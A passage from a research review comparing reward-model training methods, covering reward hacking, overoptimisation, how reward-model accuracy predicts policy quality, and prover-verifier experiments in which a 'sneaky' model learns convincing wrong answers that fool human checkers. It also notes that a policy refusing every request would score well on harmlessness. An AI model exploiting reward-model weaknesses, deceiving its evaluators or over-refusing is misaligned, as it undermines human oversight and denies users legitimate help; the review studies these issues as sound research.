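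The policies trained on adversarially trained reward models also drifted less from the starting policy. KL divergence per token was highest with the ordinary reward model and fell as the strength of adversarial training rose from medium to high. Tamber and colleagues rescaled the rewards, so smaller scores do not explain the difference. They interpret less drift together with better verdicts as a sign of less reward hacking.

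The comparison between the two KL penalties complicates this interpretation. By the judge's verdicts, the ordinary reward model's policy had a larger margin over the starting policy with the weaker penalty, which let it move further (16.3 points against 12.2). If that policy had been badly overoptimised, the weaker penalty should have made it worse. The lead from adversarial training was also no larger with the weaker penalty, where protection against overoptimisation should matter most. Adversarial training may therefore have improved the scores of fairly ordinary responses, as well as preventing extreme failures.

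High-strength training helped about as much as medium-strength training, even though it gave a slightly worse held-out loss than ordinary training. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness has benefits that ordinary tests miss. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the difference in loss is tiny and the high-strength reward model was slightly more accurate on PPE.

### REFORM under light optimisation

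Pathmanathan and Huang used REFORM's reward model in three ways on the BeaverTails safety data:

- **Best-of-n sampling** kept the highest-scoring of 16 responses.
- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)**, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trained a policy on the scores and stopped early.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trained a policy on preference pairs. The starting policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and the reward model determined which was preferred.

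A Gemini model scored the responses for harmfulness. With all three methods, REFORM's reward model led to slightly less harmful responses than the original reward model, and readability was similar. Changes in diversity were small and mixed. With PPO, responses to the same prompt varied slightly more in wording but slightly less in meaning, and with DPO they varied slightly less in both. In the published abstract, Pathmanathan and Huang claim only that REFORM "preserves downstream generation quality", which fits these results better than a claim of clear improvement.

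The tests would probably miss much of the benefit of a more robust reward model. The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 when n is 16, so the responses stay close to the starting policy's. Early stopping likewise ends PPO before the late decline that Adv-RM mostly prevented.

People also want an assistant to be helpful, but a policy that refused every request would score very well on harmfulness. REFORM's training data include refusals marked as chosen, such as the garbled one to the shampoo prank, so its reward model might encourage refusal. Measuring helpfulness on harmless requests would show whether the policy became less helpful as its responses became safer.

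### How well accuracy predicts the policy

The nine policies that Frick and colleagues trained provide the best human evidence on whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. Each reward model scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a randomly picked response became the rejected one. A policy was then trained on each reward model's pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies in blind votes.

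The table shows each reward model's accuracy on the human votes in PPE and the Arena score of the policy trained with it. Arena scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, and a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The starting policy scored 1178, with a 95% interval from 1168 to 1187.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE (%) | Arena score of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.56 | 1216 |
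| Athene-RM-8B | 64.59 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.05 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.12 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.57 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.37 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.62 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.00 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.28 | 1172 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.71, but with nine reward models the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Four of the policies scored below the starting policy, but by less than the margin of error. Two of those four were trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which Adv-RM later attacked successfully. That doesn't show that the weaknesses Adv-RM found caused the lower scores, especially since DPO used responses from an ordinary chat model.

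By contrast, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with policy quality among these reward models. Bukharin and colleagues picked checkpoints by RewardBench score, so they may not have kept the best ones for policy training.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the trained policy's Arena score better than its average accuracy did. When they emphasised low category scores, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one category. The result supports the reasoning behind adversarial training, but they compared many ways of combining the scores on only nine reward models, so the 0.80 is probably inflated.

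The policies of Tamber and colleagues seem to have improved more than accuracy alone would predict. In the table, each additional percentage point of accuracy goes with about 4 Arena points. Medium-strength training raised accuracy by 0.8 points, which predicts a win rate of about 50.5% against the ordinary reward model's policy. Counting ties as half a win, the actual rates were 51.9% and 53.1%, which suggests that held-out accuracy missed part of the benefit. The comparison is rough, though, because Tamber and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and because an LLM judge may be more consistent than human voters, which would make the same difference in quality look larger.

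Accuracy can miss such benefits because it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, whether the two responses are nearly tied or the reward model greatly overrates one of them. Wen and colleagues likewise conclude that accuracy does not fully capture the potential for overoptimisation, and find that its predictive value depends heavily on how accuracy is measured.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to correct this by weighting mistakes by the harm they do in policy training. Some mistakes are harmless, such as misordering two responses that the policy never writes. Others can help, such as giving a mediocre response a low score, which stops the policy from settling on it. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the resulting "harm-aware" accuracy usually predicted policy performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

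*RewardBench 2* (2025) cites a finding from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores for the policy's responses. A reward model could order every pair correctly but separate the responses by only 0.01 points. With β = 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of the better response over the other by only 1.1, so the policy would hardly improve.

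*RewardBench 2* also shows that the link depends on how a developer uses the reward model. Scores on the benchmark strongly predicted the results of best-of-n sampling. For RLHF, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of language models. Both came from the same family in the main policy experiments with Adv-RM, REFORM and the combined method, so the gains might not carry over to a policy from another family.

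### What people have judged

Human annotators judged Adv-RM's attacks, but they did not compare the policies trained with Adv-RM, REFORM or the combined method. Language models graded Baldo and colleagues' counselling policies and the policies that Wu and colleagues trained with paraphrases.

A reward model and an LLM judge can both overrate the same text, as may have happened when Llama 405B judged some of Adv-RM's attacks. If a policy learned to write such text, its measured quality would rise while its real quality fell. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises a similar concern about human judges, because human approval is used both to train the reward model and to evaluate the policy. People who missed an error when labelling the training data may miss it again when they evaluate the policy.

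The nearest thing to human evidence that less biased training data helps comes from OffsetBias, one of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues tested. OffsetBias was trained on data meant to counter biases in automated evaluators. It matched only 59.12% of human votes, slightly fewer than a simple rule that prefers the longer response (59.81%). Yet voters preferred the policy trained with it to the starting policy, with scores of 1200 and 1178 and 95% intervals that do not overlap. When the shorter response had won the vote, the length rule was right 6% of the time and OffsetBias 54%. A reward model can therefore score poorly on held-out votes and still be useful for training. But without a policy trained using a version of the same reward model built on ordinary data, we can't tell how much the special data contributed.

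Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested people in a different way in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small language model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were correct. They trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions that the verifier would score highly. These solutions had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and wrong when it was in its "sneaky" role. They then trained each new verifier on the prover's solutions, so it had to learn to detect the latest deceptive ones.

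People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The first result suggests that a policy trained against a robust verifier can write answers that are easier for people to check. The second points to a risk in adversarial training, because human annotators are more likely to mislabel responses when the search produces more convincing errors.

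The method needs known answers, so it is unsuitable for general reward modelling, as Bukharin and colleagues note. Also, the human test measured whether people could recognise a correct solution, not which of two chat responses they preferred.

A human comparison of the existing policies would be feasible. If people preferred the policy trained with the medium-strength reward model by the same margin as Gemini 3 Flash did, the lead would equal two standard errors after about 2,600 votes at β = 0.01, or about 900 at β = 0.02, where the margin was larger. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 votes in six days.
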